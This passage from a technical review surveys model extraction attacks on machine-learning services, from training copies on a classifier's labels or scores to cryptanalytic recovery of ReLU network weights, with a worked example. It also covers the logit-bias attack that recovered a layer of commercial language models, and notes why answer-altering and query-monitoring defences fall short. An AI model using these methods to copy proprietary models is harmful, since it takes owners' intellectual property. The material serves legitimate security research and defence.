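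The contest is harder to run with hard labels. The generator improves by learning how the disagreement changes when an image changes slightly. Scores show this, but a label usually stays the same. Sanyal and colleagues tackled the labels-only setting in 2022. *Attackers Can Do Better* gives what appears to be their result, 84.51% accuracy on CIFAR-10 after 8 million queries, against 95.5% for the target. CIFAR-10 has 50,000 training images, so the copy took 160 queries per training image.

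### A target trained on a billion images

Jagielski and colleagues tried the procedure on a much larger target, the classifier trained on a billion Instagram images. It had 193 million parameters, and its top five guesses included the right class for 97.2% of ImageNet's test photographs. Copies trained on its scores agreed with it only slightly more often than copies trained on ImageNet's free labels, and were only slightly more accurate.

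When trained on a tenth of ImageNet's training photographs, about 130,000, the larger of the two copies had a top-five accuracy of 83.5% with the free labels and 84.8% with the target's scores. With all 1.3 million photographs, the figures were 93.7% and 94.3%. The billion private images behind the target therefore gave this copier an advantage of 1.3 points with the smaller set and 0.6 with the full set.

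A technique that needs no extra queries helped about as much. The copier rotates unlabelled photographs by 0, 90, 180 or 270 degrees and trains the network to recognise the rotation as well as the class, which teaches it something about what the photographs contain. With a tenth of the labels, this raised accuracy from 83.5% to 85.1% for the free labels and from 84.8% to 86.2% for the target's scores.

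On CIFAR-10, Jagielski and colleagues gave the copier all 50,000 training images without their labels and allowed only a few queries. They trained the copy with MixMatch, a method that guesses labels for the remaining images and trains on those guesses as well as the target's answers. With 250 queries, the copy reached 88.0% accuracy, compared with 53.4% for ordinary training on the same answers. With 4,000 queries, the figures were 93.3% and 86.5%. The target's own accuracy was 95.75%. The copier needed few queries but had every image that the target had learned from, and one person could label 250 of those images by hand in an afternoon.

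### What hard labels cost

When a service returns only labels, the loss to the copier varies enormously with the inputs. *Attackers Can Do Better* collects results from several attacks on CIFAR-10 that researchers ran both ways:

| Inputs sent to the target | Queries | Result with scores | Result with labels only |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Unrelated photographs (Atli and colleagues) | 100,000 | 88.20% accuracy | 53.60% accuracy |
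| Unrelated photographs, chosen by active learning | 10,000 | 77.29% agreement | 64.23% agreement |
| Unrelated photographs, improved by reconstructing images from the target | 10,000 | 77.80% agreement | 75.40% agreement |
| Generated images (probably Sanyal and colleagues) | 8 million | 91.24% accuracy | 84.51% accuracy |
| Generated images, another method | 20 million | 91.34% accuracy | 78.72% accuracy |

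All the earlier papers in that review that compared labels with scores found that scores made better copies. But Shafran and colleagues found that when the copier's inputs came from the target's own training set, copies trained on labels and copies trained on full probability scores were almost equally accurate. Scores helped somewhat only when the copier had few such inputs and its other queries were very different from them.

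A likely explanation is that a good classifier is nearly certain about most of the images it was built for. If it gives a photograph probabilities of 0.99, 0.007 and 0.003, the label "cat" leaves out very little. A photograph of a bridge, which it wasn't built to classify, might get 0.40, 0.35 and 0.25, and then the label leaves out most of what the target computed. A copier who receives only labels, and whose images are unlike those the target was built for, can partly compensate by sending more queries, as Correia-Silva and colleagues did with 3.4 million.

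### The target as a labelling service

Shafran and colleagues used this pattern to question whether most extraction attacks have the benefits claimed for them. A copier who already has suitable images may save only the cost of labelling them, whereas extraction is usually assumed to save the cost of collecting data as well.

To test this, they gave copiers between 0% and 50% of a target's training inputs. Each copier had a budget equal to the size of the training set and could fill the rest of it with other material, such as photographs of house numbers or random noise. As a control, another copier used the real training inputs alone. The two main tasks were CIFAR-10 and MNLI, a test of whether one sentence follows from another.

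On CIFAR-10, where the target was 95.54% accurate, the control copier reached 79.21% with a tenth of the training images and 92.09% with half. On MNLI, where the target was 83.64% accurate, it reached 77.85% and 81.94% with the same fractions of the training data. Extra queries raised the accuracy of a CIFAR-10 copier by up to 50% when it had 1% of the training images, but by at most 1.4% when it had half.

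They then trained copies on the data sets' original labels, without querying the target. These copies had nearly the same results as copies trained on the target's labels or probabilities, and they learned no more slowly. So for a copier with suitable inputs, the target was about as useful as a team of human annotators.

Paying annotators may also cost less than querying the target. Shafran and colleagues calculated that labelling all 60,000 CIFAR-10 images would cost $2,000 through Google or $2,400 through Amazon. A data-free attack with 20 million queries costs less than $2,400 only if each query costs under $0.00012. At Google's minimum price in 2016, the queries would cost $10,000. Someone querying only 3,000 real training images could pay 80 cents a label and break even. But this second comparison makes copying look better than it is, because even with 5,000 of those images the copy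 was 16 points less accurate than the target.

Unrelated queries can still replace suitable images if the target's behaviour on them reveals something about its behaviour on the real task. Shafran and colleagues give the example of a straight boundary, y = x, where only the part between x = 20 and x = 80 matters. Two points anywhere on the line are enough to draw it. If the line bends at 20 and at 80, points outside that range reveal nothing about the part inside. A copier who doesn't know where the bends are has to work out five parameters instead of one, and needs at least six points to do it.

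They built real targets with this property, which returned a consistent but false answer whenever the original model's confidence fell below a threshold. Copiers who relied on unrelated or generated images then did about as well as, or worse than, the control copier, who had sent no extra queries. The effect was weaker for some of the text queries, which were too similar to the real data.

The experiment shows what these attacks depend on, but most targets have no such trap. The expression classifiers that Correia-Silva and colleagues copied did reveal a lot through their outputs on irrelevant photographs. The comparison with annotators also works best for tasks that anyone can do. Shafran and colleagues concede that medical images are different, since labelling them takes a specialist's time. Annotators can't help a copier who wants to reproduce the target's mistakes, although copies trained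 on labels reproduce those poorly too.

### Fewer queries, better images

*Attackers Can Do Better* draws a more alarming conclusion from similar evidence. The researchers trained 180 copies of each of three CIFAR-10 classifiers, using only labels and at most 45,000 queries. The images came from CIFAR-10, from CINIC-10, a harder collection with the same kinds of content, or from Stable Diffusion, a public image generator. The table shows how often one type of copy agreed with a target that was 93.61% accurate.

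| Source of the images | 1,000 queries | 10,000 queries | 45,000 queries |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| CIFAR-10 | 82.50% | 91.01% | 93.40% |
| CINIC-10 | 71.49% | 84.69% | 89.64% |
| Stable Diffusion | 66.32% | 73.40% | 77.28% |

Active learning raised the result for 10,000 generated images to 78.55%, higher than the result for 45,000 images without it. With 1,000 or 5,000 queries it sometimes lowered the result, probably because the first copy was too crude to be used to select useful images. The copy trained on 10,000 chosen images had an accuracy of 78.51%, almost the same as an earlier data-free attack had achieved with 20 million labels. Two other attacks reached 84.51% and 87.93%, but each used 8 million labels.

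The authors call their attack data-free, although Stable Diffusion was trained on a vast number of real pictures and the copy started from a network trained on ImageNet. The copier needed fewer queries because it had more prior knowledge, as Shafran and colleagues would have predicted. The two groups differ mainly over how hard that knowledge is to get. Shafran and colleagues count suitable data as a cost comparable to the owner's, but by 2025 a copier could download an image generator and make passable substitutes for real pictures.

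A copy's accuracy can also be misleading. With 45,000 of the original training images, a copy reached 96.67% accuracy, while its target had 93.61%. Imitating the target's errors cannot explain this improvement. The copy started from a pretrained network, unlike this target, and a network usually labels its own training images almost perfectly, so the copier probably received something close to the original labels.

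The stopping rule in step 5 can also mislead, because when agreement levels off, the copier knows only that the copy has stopped improving on images like those already collected. After 10,000 queries with generated images, a copy of the most accurate target agreed with it on 97.10% of the generated images kept out of training, but on only 70.63% of real test images. With CINIC-10, the copier's own images underestimated agreement, giving 80.73% compared with 86.38% on the test images.

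Comparisons between attacks are less certain than the percentages suggest. In *I Stolenly Swear That I Am Up to (No) Good*, Oliynyk, Mayer and colleagues (2025) examined 47 papers on copying image classifiers. They sorted the attacks by the copier's data, the type of answer the target gave and whether copy and target shared an architecture, which gives 24 possible settings. No setting had more than 11 papers, and a quarter had none. Only seven of the 47 papers stated whether the target had started from a pretrained network, and 18 stated this for the copy. This omission is serious because a pretrained start can raise a copy's accuracy above its target's.

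The papers also tested a narrow range of targets. Of the 47 papers, 38 used CIFAR-10, and none tested newer designs such as vision transformers. The evidence is therefore strong for small images and older networks but limited for anything else. Oliynyk and colleagues recommend reporting both accuracy and agreement, and dividing the number of queries by the size of the target's training set. Most attacks with real images used no more than one query per training image, while the data-free attacks with millions of queries used at least 100 per training image.

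### Altered answers and monitored queries

An owner can try to spoil a copy by altering the answers, or watch for suspicious queries and intervene. Altering answers works poorly when a service returns only labels, because the owner can't adjust a label slightly, and any change gives a customer a different answer, usually a wrong one. *Attackers Can Do Better* tested two defences that altered about 1% of labels, and in most cases the copies' performance fell by no more than 1%. The modified targets of Shafran and colleagues did more damage to copies, but they give false answers whenever the original model is unsure, including to honest customers who send difficult images. The main problem with monitoring is false alarms, because a copier's photographs of cats and dogs look like anyone else's, and a monitor strict enough to flag them would also flag paying customers.

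## Sorting extraction by what is taken and how closely it matches, 2019 to 2025

By 2019, researchers were using "extraction" for different results. Lowd and Meek had recovered the weights of linear classifiers, while Correia-Silva and colleagues had trained networks that classified most photographs correctly without matching the target's weights. Percentages were also ambiguous, because some papers reported how often a copy was correct and others how often it gave the same answer as the target. When Jagielski and colleagues compared their work with an earlier attack that had read a network's weights from electromagnetic signals, they couldn't tell how often the earlier copy agreed with its target, because the paper gave only the copy's accuracy.

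"High Accuracy and High Fidelity Extraction of Neural Networks" proposed sorting attacks by the copier's goal and linked the goals to two motives. What the paper calls theft requires only a model that performs the task, whereas reconnaissance for a later attack requires one that repeats the target's mistakes.

### Four definitions

Let f be the target and g the copy. From the loosest match to the closest, the goals are:

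- Task accuracy: g should be correct as often as possible. The measure is the probability that g gives the true label y, for pairs (x, y) drawn from the task the target was built for.
- Fidelity: g should repeat f. The copier states a distribution D of inputs and a rule S for deciding whether two answers match. The measure is the probability that g(x) and f(x) match under S, for x drawn from D.
- Functional equivalence: g(x) = f(x) for every possible input x.
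- Exact extraction: g has the same architecture as f and the same value for every parameter.

Jagielski and colleagues include exact extraction only as a "strawman", because queries can't distinguish a ReLU network from one with its neurons reordered or rescaled. From answers alone, a copier can at most get a functionally equivalent model.

A fidelity figure means little without the distribution of inputs it was measured on. Someone copying a model to design adversarial examples needs the copy to agree with the original on slightly altered images, while someone trying to find out whether a particular record was in the training data needs agreement on real inputs, including unusual ones. Fidelity on real images is much easier to reach than functional equivalence because real images fill only a tiny part of the space of possible inputs.

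Whether a copy matches its target also depends on the rule for comparing their answers. Jagielski and colleagues count two answers as the same if they have the same top label. Under that rule, a target that gives a photograph a 0.727 probability of being a cat matches a copy that gives it 0.51. The pair would fail a stricter rule that required the probabilities to be within 0.01 of each other. A functionally equivalent copy passes under every rule and on every distribution of inputs.

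### A target with 100 errors

Suppose a target sorts 1,000 inputs into two classes and is right on 900 of them. Three copies could compare with it like this:

| Copy | Accuracy | Fidelity |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Makes the same 100 errors as the target | 90% | 100% |
| Makes no errors | 100% | 90% |
| Makes 100 errors, all on inputs that the target gets right | 90% | 80% |

The perfect classifier disagrees with the target on exactly the 100 inputs that the target gets wrong. It is the best of the three for anyone who wants correct answers, and it needn't have come from the target. It is useless to a spammer looking for messages that the target wrongly lets through, because it makes none of the target's mistakes. The last copy is as accurate as the target but disagrees with it on 200 inputs, 100 that the target gets wrong and 100 that the copy gets wrong.

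If the target and the copy each make 100 errors on 1,000 inputs with two classes, the copy's fidelity is 80% plus 0.2 percentage points for every error they share. If their errors were unrelated, they would share about 10 and agree on 82% of the inputs. With more classes, both models can be wrong on the same input but give different answers, which lowers the agreement.

Fidelity limits how far the copy's accuracy can differ from the target's. A copy that agrees with this target on 95% of the inputs must have an accuracy between 85% and 95%, because it gives a different answer on only 50 of them. But equal accuracy guarantees very little fidelity, as the last row of the table shows. Accuracy and fidelity also conflict whenever the target is imperfect. On each of the 100 inputs the target gets wrong, the copy can give either the right answer or the target's answer.

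### What training on answers leaves to chance

Jagielski and colleagues argue that training cannot guarantee functional equivalence, because the labels a copy gives depend partly on accidents of its training and not only on the target. A network starts from random weights and processes its training examples in a random order, and graphics processors can introduce small variations of their own. Two copies trained on the same set of answers can therefore give different labels to a new image, in which case at least one of them disagrees with the target. Even a copier with the target's entire training set would have to reproduce all of these accidents to guarantee an equivalent copy.

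The researchers measured the effect on Fashion-MNIST, a set of small pictures of clothing, using models that were about 90% accurate. The copier knew every detail of how the target was trained. They trained ten models in each condition, varying whether the models shared the target's initial weights and data order.

| Inputs | Agreement with the same initial weights and data order | Agreement with both different |
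| --- | --- | --- |
| Test images | 93.7% | 93.4% |
| Adversarial examples designed on the target | 73.6% | 67.1% |
| Random noise | 65.7% | 60.2% |

Even with the same random choices, agreement on ordinary images reached only 93.7%, and the researchers attribute the remaining disagreement to the graphics processor. Two models that are each wrong on 10% of the images could agree on as few as 80%, so if they agree on 93.4%, at least two thirds of each model's errors are on images the other also gets wrong. Training therefore reproduces many of the target's mistakes, but not all, and it does much worse on inputs unlike the training data.

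Most of the disagreement is over unusual images. Jagielski and colleagues ranked the test images by how typical they were of their class and compared the labels that 90 models from the experiment gave them. On the measures of typicality that best predicted agreement, nearly all the models gave the same labels to roughly the most typical half of the images.

This evidence does not prove that training must fail. The set of answers was fixed, but a real copier could query the target with images on which two copies disagree and then train again. The argument is also weak for logistic regression with a penalty on large weights, because every training run heads for the same single minimum.

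For deep networks, Jagielski and colleagues also cite a theorem by Das and colleagues about networks with random weights. It shows that the number of samples needed to imitate such a network grows exponentially with its depth for algorithms that learn only from noisy averages over the data, a class that includes ordinary gradient descent. Trained networks don't have random weights, so the theorem doesn't establish whether the same is true of them.

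A copier can resell predictions even if the copy doesn't match the target perfectly. In their 2023 survey, Oliynyk and colleagues describe a scheme in which the copy answers a query when its confidence is high and forwards the rest to the target. The reseller still pays for the forwarded queries but can make a profit on the others.

### Two hardness results

Calculating the weights directly avoids the randomness of training, but two theorems by Jagielski and colleagues limit what any method can guarantee. The first concerns the number of queries. For example, a target model might take an image with 256 brightness levels per pixel and return 0 unless one particular pixel has the value 200 and another has the value 17. A copier who doesn't know the two values may have to try all 65,536 combinations, because each answer of 0 rules out only one. Seeing logits instead of labels doesn't help.

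A small ReLU network can compute a function like this. For an interval from a to b with midpoint m, the expression ReLU(x − a) − 2·ReLU(x − m) + ReLU(x − b) is zero outside the interval and rises to a peak at m. It takes three neurons for each pixel. Scale every peak to 1, add the bumps for k pixels, subtract k − 1 and apply ReLU once more. With two pixels, the result is 2 − 1 = 1 if both have the right value, and 0 if only one does. (The published formula divides each bump by the full width of its interval, which would leave the peak at one half. The construction needs half the width.)

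With p possible values per pixel, the copier needs on the order of p^k queries in the worst case. For k = 10 pixels with 256 values each, which takes a network of only 30 neurons, that is 256^10, or about 10^24. But a copier who sent no queries and always returned 0 would match the two-pixel target on more than 99.99% of random images. The theorem therefore rules out a guarantee of functional equivalence, but it does not rule out high fidelity. It matters most when the model's purpose is to detect the rare exception, as in a network that checks a password.

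The other theorem is about checking a copy when one has the parameters of both models. Jagielski and colleagues proved that deciding whether two networks are functionally equivalent is NP-hard, which again means no known method is always fast. Their proof turns a known hard problem, subset sum, into a pair of networks. Subset sum is the problem of deciding whether some of the numbers in a list add up to a given total.

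For example, the puzzle might be to choose numbers from 3, 5 and 8 that add up to 11. One network always returns 0. The other has three inputs, each 0 or 1, that determine which numbers are included. It uses the same kind of bump to return a nonzero value only when the included numbers add up to 11. The input (1, 0, 1) gives 3 + 8 = 11, so the networks differ. If the total were 10, no selection would reach it, and the networks would agree on all eight inputs. A fast general test for equivalence would therefore solve every such puzzle quickly, even one with 60 numbers and about 10^18 possible selections.

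Testing a copy on 10,000 inputs can show that it matches the target very closely on similar inputs, but it can't rule out a rare exception elsewhere. Someone who claims to have a functionally equivalent copy must therefore rely on assumptions about the target, as Jagielski and colleagues do in their attack, which recovers the weights of networks with one hidden layer from high-precision logits.

### Properties and behaviour

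In their 2023 survey, Oliynyk and colleagues classify attacks first by whether the copier takes exact properties of the model or its approximate behaviour. Exact properties are the architecture, the learned parameters and the training hyperparameters, which are settings the owner chose before training. A copier of behaviour may want to match the target's accuracy or its predictions, either on real data or on adversarial examples. They treat the earlier taxonomy by Jagielski and colleagues as one of behaviour stealing from neural networks, although that taxonomy also covers attacks on linear models and decision trees.

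Hyperparameters can be valuable because finding good ones takes expertise and many trials. One of them is λ, the strength of the penalty on large weights, and Wang and Gong found a way to calculate it. Training minimises the loss on the training data plus λ times the penalty, and at a minimum the slope of that total is zero. Suppose a model has a single weight of 2 and the penalty is the weight squared, which has a slope of 4 at that point. If the slope of the loss is −0.4, then −0.4 + 4λ = 0, so λ is 0.1. A model with many weights has one such equation per weight, and the copier looks for the λ that best fits them all. The method requires the model's parameters, so someone with only user-level access would have to extract those first.

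For architecture, the survey lists a method by Oh and colleagues that uses queries alone. They trained 10,000 small digit classifiers with different layers and training settings, then trained another network, a meta-model, to predict a classifier's design from its outputs. The meta-model was right 80.1% of the time, compared with 34.9% for chance. Training the 10,000 classifiers took 40 days on a graphics processor. The meta-model can choose only among designs it was trained on, so it would fail on a target with an unusual layer.

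Most attacks on architecture use side channels, which are traces a computation leaves outside its intended output. In one version, a program running on the same machine as the target clears a piece of shared code from the processor's fast memory, waits, and times how long the code takes to load again. If it loads quickly, the target has used that code since it was cleared. The pattern of use shows which operations the network performed, and Hong and colleagues used it to pick out two common image classifiers from 13 candidates. According to Oliynyk and colleagues, such timing and cache attacks reveal only the architecture. A copier with physical access can measure power consumption or electromagnetic signals, which can also reveal parameters, though often only some of them.

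Anyone who recovers a model's learned parameters also gets its behaviour. The recovery method depends on the type of model. Lowd and Meek's search works on linear classifiers, equation solving on regressions and small networks, and path-finding on decision trees. For ReLU networks, copiers find the inputs at which individual neurons switch on or off and use them to work out the weights.

When behaviour is the goal, copiers almost always train a copy on the target's answers. Tensorization also produces a model with the target's behaviour and different parameters, but it builds a tensor train directly from the answers. Oliynyk and colleagues sort these attacks by the published metrics. Attacks evaluated by accuracy go under "level of effectiveness", those evaluated by fidelity go under "prediction consistency", and those evaluated by both go under both. This is practical, but the same copy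 changes category if someone measures it differently.

In their survey, Oliynyk and colleagues are stricter about claims to have stolen parameters. Roberts and colleagues trained copies by sending random noise to their targets and called this parameter stealing. Oliynyk and colleagues class it as behaviour stealing because the parameters came from training a new model.

Recovering a model's parameters takes far more queries per parameter than copying its behavior. Equation solving takes between one and four. For attacks that recover the weights of ReLU networks, the survey gives about 312 queries per parameter for a network with 210 parameters, falling to 12 for networks with tens of thousands. The network copied with unrelated photographs in 2018 had an estimated 138 million parameters, and copying it took about 0.02 queries per parameter. That is too few labels to determine the parameters,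 so training finds one of the many settings that roughly fit the answers. This is also why two training runs can produce different copies.

Oliynyk and colleagues measure the theft of exact properties by the difference between the recovered values and the real ones. This is straightforward for a regression, but for a ReLU network the comparison makes sense only after matching up the neurons and their scales. "Exact" is therefore a weaker requirement in this taxonomy than in Jagielski and colleagues' definition, which queries can never satisfy.

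### The surveys of 2025

In 2025, Oliynyk and colleagues combined the two taxonomies for attacks on image classifiers. They judge a copy of a model's behaviour by its accuracy, fidelity and transferability. Transferability is the share of adversarial examples designed on the copy that also fool the target. None of the three measures appears in all 47 papers they reviewed.

Transferability can be high even when fidelity is modest, because it only requires that images altered to fool the copy also fool the target. The 2023 survey reports fidelity of 61% to 89% and transferability of 96% to 97% for the copies by Papernot and colleagues. But transferability also depends on how much the researcher changes the images. Among 12 papers that reported the largest permitted change, it ranged from 0.01 to 0.9. Bigger changes fool the target more easily, so Oliynyk and colleagues advise against using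 transferability scores to compare attacks.

Oliynyk and colleagues also found that researchers disagree about what data a copier starts with. If half of a data set trains the target and the other half trains the copy, some researchers say that the copier has the original data, and others say only similar data. Oliynyk and colleagues count this as original data. These choices can determine which attacks look comparable, but few of the papers included their assumptions, so the reviewers had to infer most of them from the experiments.

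In a 2025 survey, Zhao and colleagues sort attacks by the channel through which information leaks, with categories for queries, data, side channels and gradients (how an output would change if the input changed slightly). This helps a model's owner decide what to protect, but the categories overlap, because anyone who trains a copy on the target's answers uses both queries and data. Another category covers text, images and graphs, which are kinds of input rather than channels.

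Surveys of language models also separate behaviour from internals, but under other names. *A Survey on Model Extraction Attacks and Defenses for Large Language Models* (2025) distinguishes copying a model's general abilities, copying a targeted ability, and recovering its parameters or architecture. Confusingly, it calls all three functionality extraction. *AI Security in the Foundation Model Era* (2026) separates functionality from architecture, and divides attacks on functionality by whether the copier has suitable data.

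*JudgeStealer* (2026) uses the term "component extraction" for the recovery of weights or design details. One example is an attack that recovers a single layer of a language model, the one that converts between the model's internal numbers and words. This result has no place on Jagielski and colleagues' scale of goals, because a copier can have the layer's numbers right and still be unable to answer any query with them. The attack fits easily into Oliynyk and colleagues' taxonomy as a partial theft of parameters.

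### Extraction in the NIST and MITRE catalogues

Security staff are more likely to come across extraction in a general catalogue of attacks, such as the one Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues (2025) wrote for the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the US standards agency. *Adversarial Machine Learning* divides AI systems into predictive ones, such as classifiers, and generative ones, such as chatbots. Its index lists model extraction as a privacy compromise for predictive systems, next to attacks that reconstruct training data or test whether a person's record was part of it. "Privacy" here covers the confidentiality of the model as well as of people's data.

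Under generative systems, the index lists the extraction of prompts and data but not of models. An engineer looking for ways to copy a language model would have to check the list for predictive systems instead. In June 2025, NIST announced an error on the page where the index begins, so a later edition may differ. The guidance is voluntary and sets no legal standard.

MITRE, a US non-profit research organisation, maintains ATLAS, a catalogue of techniques for attacking AI systems. Its entry *Extract AI Model* defines the technique as querying a private model repeatedly and using its answers as labels to train a separate one. Read strictly, this definition excludes equation solving, which extracts a model without training on labels. *Extract AI Model* belongs to a broader entry, *Exfiltration via AI Inference API*, which also covers attacks on the privacy of training data.

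MITRE's catalogue links extraction to a harm it calls *AI Intellectual Property Theft*, on the grounds that a copier can use the service without limit and without paying its owner. It lists the means of access separately, under *AI Model Inference API Access*, which covers "legitimate access to the inference API", including a paying customer's. NIST's index classifies extraction as a violation of confidentiality, whereas MITRE also describes the result as theft.

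### The main families of attack

In this table, "labels" and "scores" mean answers to inputs that the copier has chosen.

| Family | Access needed | What the copier obtains | Measure of success |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Lowd and Meek's search | Labels, and one example of each class | Relative weights of a linear classifier | Error in the weights, fidelity |
| Equation solving for parameters | Scores, and the type of model | Parameters of a regression or small network | Error in the parameters, fidelity |
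| Path-finding | Labels, with scores or tags that identify the leaves | The rules of a decision tree | Fidelity |
| Parameter recovery for ReLU networks | Scores, or in later attacks labels only | Weights and biases, up to reordering and rescaling | Error after matching the neurons, fidelity |
| Training on answers | Labels or scores, and real or generated inputs | Approximate behaviour | Accuracy, fidelity, transferability |
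| Meta-model | Answers to queries, and thousands of the copier's own networks | Architecture and some training settings | Share of settings guessed correctly |
| Equation solving for hyperparameters | The model's parameters and training data | Strength of the penalty on large weights | Error in the value |
| Software side channels | A program on the target's machine | Architecture | Match with the real design |
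| Hardware side channels | Physical access to the device | Architecture and some or all parameters | Match with the real design, error in the parameters |

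## Recovering a network's parameters, first from scores and then from labels, 2020 to 2026

A copy trained on a target model's answers still gives some different answers, partly because training starts from random weights. Calculating the weights directly avoids that source of error. This is possible for ReLU networks because the slope of the logits jumps wherever a neuron switches on or off. In a network with one hidden layer, the size of the jump depends only on the weights into and out of that neuron.

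Cryptographers took up the problem because a ReLU network, like a block cipher, alternates linear and non-linear steps with secret numbers built into them. One way to attack a cipher is to compare its outputs for two slightly different inputs. *Is the Hard-Label Cryptanalytic Model Extraction Really Polynomial?* points out that this works so well on networks because a network's output changes in proportion to a tiny change of input until a neuron switches, whereas the same change scrambles the output of a good cipher. Much of the work since 2020 has appeared at the cryptography conferences Crypto, Eurocrypt and Asiacrypt.

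### A network with one hidden neuron

Suppose a target takes two inputs and returns the score 5·ReLU(2x − 4y − 6) + 1. The copier knows that it has one hidden neuron but knows none of the numbers. The method of Jagielski and colleagues would go like this:

1. Find the switch. Along the line y = 0, the score near x = 0 is 1 and doesn't change. Near x = 5 it is 21 and rises by 10 per unit. Extended towards each other, these two straight lines meet at x = 3. The target returns 1 at (3, 0), which is the value the lines predict there, so the copier has found the switch without bisection. A different value would have meant that more than one neuron switched in between.
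2. Measure the jump in each direction. The copier steps 0.1 to either side of (3, 0), adds the two scores and subtracts twice the score at (3, 0). In the x direction this gives 2 + 1 − 2 = 1, and in the y direction 1 + 3 − 2 = 2. The weight on y is therefore twice the size of the weight on x.
3. Compare their signs. If the copier moves x and y together, the same sum gives 1. Two weights with the same sign would have reinforced each other and given 3, so these have opposite signs, and the neuron computes a multiple of x − 2y − 3. (The −3 makes it zero at (3, 0).)
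4. Find the side on which the neuron is on. The score is 11 at (4, 0) and 1 at (2, 0), so the neuron is on where x is larger.

The copy is 10·ReLU(x − 2y − 3) + 1, which equals the target everywhere. The cryptographic papers call the result of step 3 the neuron's signature, meaning its weights up to scale and an overall sign. Step 4, sign recovery, has to be separate because ReLU(z) and ReLU(−z) both raise the slope by the same amount at z = 0, so the jump alone can't distinguish them.

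In a larger network, the output usually changes on both sides of a switch because other neurons are on. Jagielski and colleagues avoid this by finding an input at which every hidden neuron is exactly at its switching point, and then a direction that affects only one of them. Along that direction, the output changes on the neuron's active side and stays constant on the other. Such inputs exist when the network has more input dimensions than hidden neurons. Once the hidden layer is known, the output layer can be found by solving linear equations.

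"High Accuracy and High Fidelity Extraction of Neural Networks" (2020) reports tests of its attack on networks with one hidden layer, using logits in 64-bit precision. With 12,500 parameters, a copy took about 150,000 queries and agreed with its target on all 10,000 MNIST test images. With 100,000 parameters, it took about 1.2 million queries and agreed on 99.98%. The average error in the first layer's weights was 0.0000009, compared with 0.0025 for an earlier attack that used electromagnetic signals.

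The remaining errors came from about one slope measurement in 10,000. One wrong weight does little harm in itself, but the copier uses it to calculate the neuron's bias, and a wrong bias affects the output whenever the neuron is on. A hybrid attack used training to repair such errors and reached 99.31% agreement on a network of 400,000 parameters with 4.8 million queries.

### Working through the layers

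Jagielski and colleagues gave three reasons why their attack doesn't extend beyond one hidden layer. In a deeper network, a copier who sees the slope jump doesn't know which layer the switching neuron is in. The copier also can't set a deep neuron's inputs freely, since they are the outputs of other neurons. And small errors in one layer cause larger ones in the next.

Knowing one layer helps a copier recover the next. Suppose the first layer computes u = ReLU(x) and v = ReLU(y), and a neuron in the second layer computes ReLU(u + 2v − 4). Where x and y are both positive, this neuron switches along the sloping line x + 2y = 4. Where y is negative, v is zero and the neuron switches along the vertical line x = 4. The switching line therefore has a corner at (4, 0) when plotted in x and y. But a copier who already has the first layer can calculate u and v for any input, and plotted in u and v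 the switching line is straight, u + 2v = 4. The one-layer method then applies again, so the copier can "peel off" the layers in order.

The example also shows a difficulty that recurs in all the later attacks. The neuron's weight on v has no effect at switching points where y is negative, so the copier can't recover it from those points and needs others where v is on.

At Crypto 2020, Carlini, Jagielski and Mironov presented an attack on deeper networks in *Cryptanalytic Extraction of Neural Network Models*. They reported extracting a digit classifier with 100,000 parameters in about 3 million queries and under an hour. Its outputs differed from the target's by at most 2^−25, or about 0.00000003. A network with 4,000 parameters took about 370,000 queries, with a worst error of 2^−40.4. *Algebraic Cryptanalytic Extraction on Hard-Label Neural Networks* identifies sign recovery as the attack's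 weakness. The number of queries grew only polynomially with the size of the network, but the time spent guessing signs grew exponentially. A layer of 256 neurons has 2^256 possible combinations of signs, or about 10^77.

In *Polynomial Time Cryptanalytic Extraction of Neural Network Models*, presented at Eurocrypt 2024, Canales-Martínez, Chávez-Saab and colleagues removed the need to guess neurons' signs. Their "neuron wiggle" makes a small change to the input that pushes the chosen neuron's sum up, then one that pushes it down. The ReLU lets the change through to the output on the neuron's active side and blocks it on the inactive side. Other neurons respond to both changes and blur the comparison, so the copier repeats it at many points and takes the side with the larger effect to be the active one. The team applied this to a CIFAR-10 classifier with 3,072 inputs, eight hidden layers of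 256 neurons and about 1.2 million parameters, and found the signs in 30 minutes on a 256-core computer.

That time covers only the signs, not the whole extraction. According to the algebraic paper, Foerster and colleagues combined the 2020 and 2024 methods into an end-to-end attack later in 2024, and Liu and colleagues extended parameter recovery to deeper layers at Eurocrypt 2026. By then, other groups had used scores to recover convolutional networks, which apply one small set of weights across the whole image.

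### One layer of a commercial language model

*Stealing Part of a Production Language Model* (Carlini, Paleka and colleagues, 2024) used scores to recover a single layer of commercial models. The last layer of a language model turns a list of internal numbers into one logit for each token (a word or part of a word) in its vocabulary. Because the vocabulary is much larger than the internal list, the logits can't vary freely. With two internal numbers and three tokens, for example, every possible set of logits lies on one plane. A copier who collects enough sets can count the dimensions they occupy, which gives the length of the internal list, and can calculate the layer up to a change of coordinates. The researchers recovered the last layers of two OpenAI models, Ada and Babbage, for under $20, and found that their internal lists have 1,024 and 2,048 numbers. They also measured the length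 for GPT-3.5 Turbo and estimated that recovering its layer would cost under $2,000. The services showed log-probabilities only for the few likeliest tokens, so the main attack used "logit bias", an option for raising the logits of chosen tokens, to reveal different tokens in turn. A slower version needed no log-probabilities, only logit bias and the token the model produced. The proposed defences included refusing requests that combine logit bias with log-probabilities, and OpenAI and Google both changed their interfaces to make the attack harder.

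### What labels cannot determine

A service that returns only labels hides every slope, and some facts about the network can never be recovered from labels. Ito, Miura and Todo (2026), in *End-to-End Hard-Label Cryptanalytic Model Extraction Using Efficient Sign Recovery*, mention that multiplying all the logits by the same positive number preserves every label, as does adding the same linear function of the input, plus a constant, to every logit.

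The target gives the photograph logits of 4 for cat, 3 for dog and −1 for car. A copy whose logits are ten times as large returns 40, 30 and −10 and still answers "cat". A copy that adds 7x + 2 to each logit returns 13, 12 and 8 when x = 1, and also answers "cat". The addition doesn't affect the probabilities, but the multiplication raises the probability of "cat" from 0.727 to more than 0.9999. A copier who has only labels can therefore reproduce all of the target's decisions without learning its confidence in any of them.

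### Bends in the decision boundary

A copier who can't see slopes can look for bends in the decision boundary, which occur where a neuron switches on or off. Suppose the logit for cat minus the logit for dog is x − 3y + 2 + 3·ReLU(x + y − 2), so the label changes where this difference is zero. While the neuron is off, the boundary is the line x − 3y + 2 = 0, which climbs through (−2, 0) to (1, 1). Beyond that point the neuron is on, the formula simplifies to 4x − 4, and the boundary turns straight up along x = 1.

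The copier learns from the bend at (1, 1) that some neuron switches there, but the switching line could pass through that point at any angle. If the same neuron also bends the boundary between two other classes at (3, −1), the copier can draw the line through both points, x + y = 2. This equation gives the neuron's weights and bias up to scale and sign.

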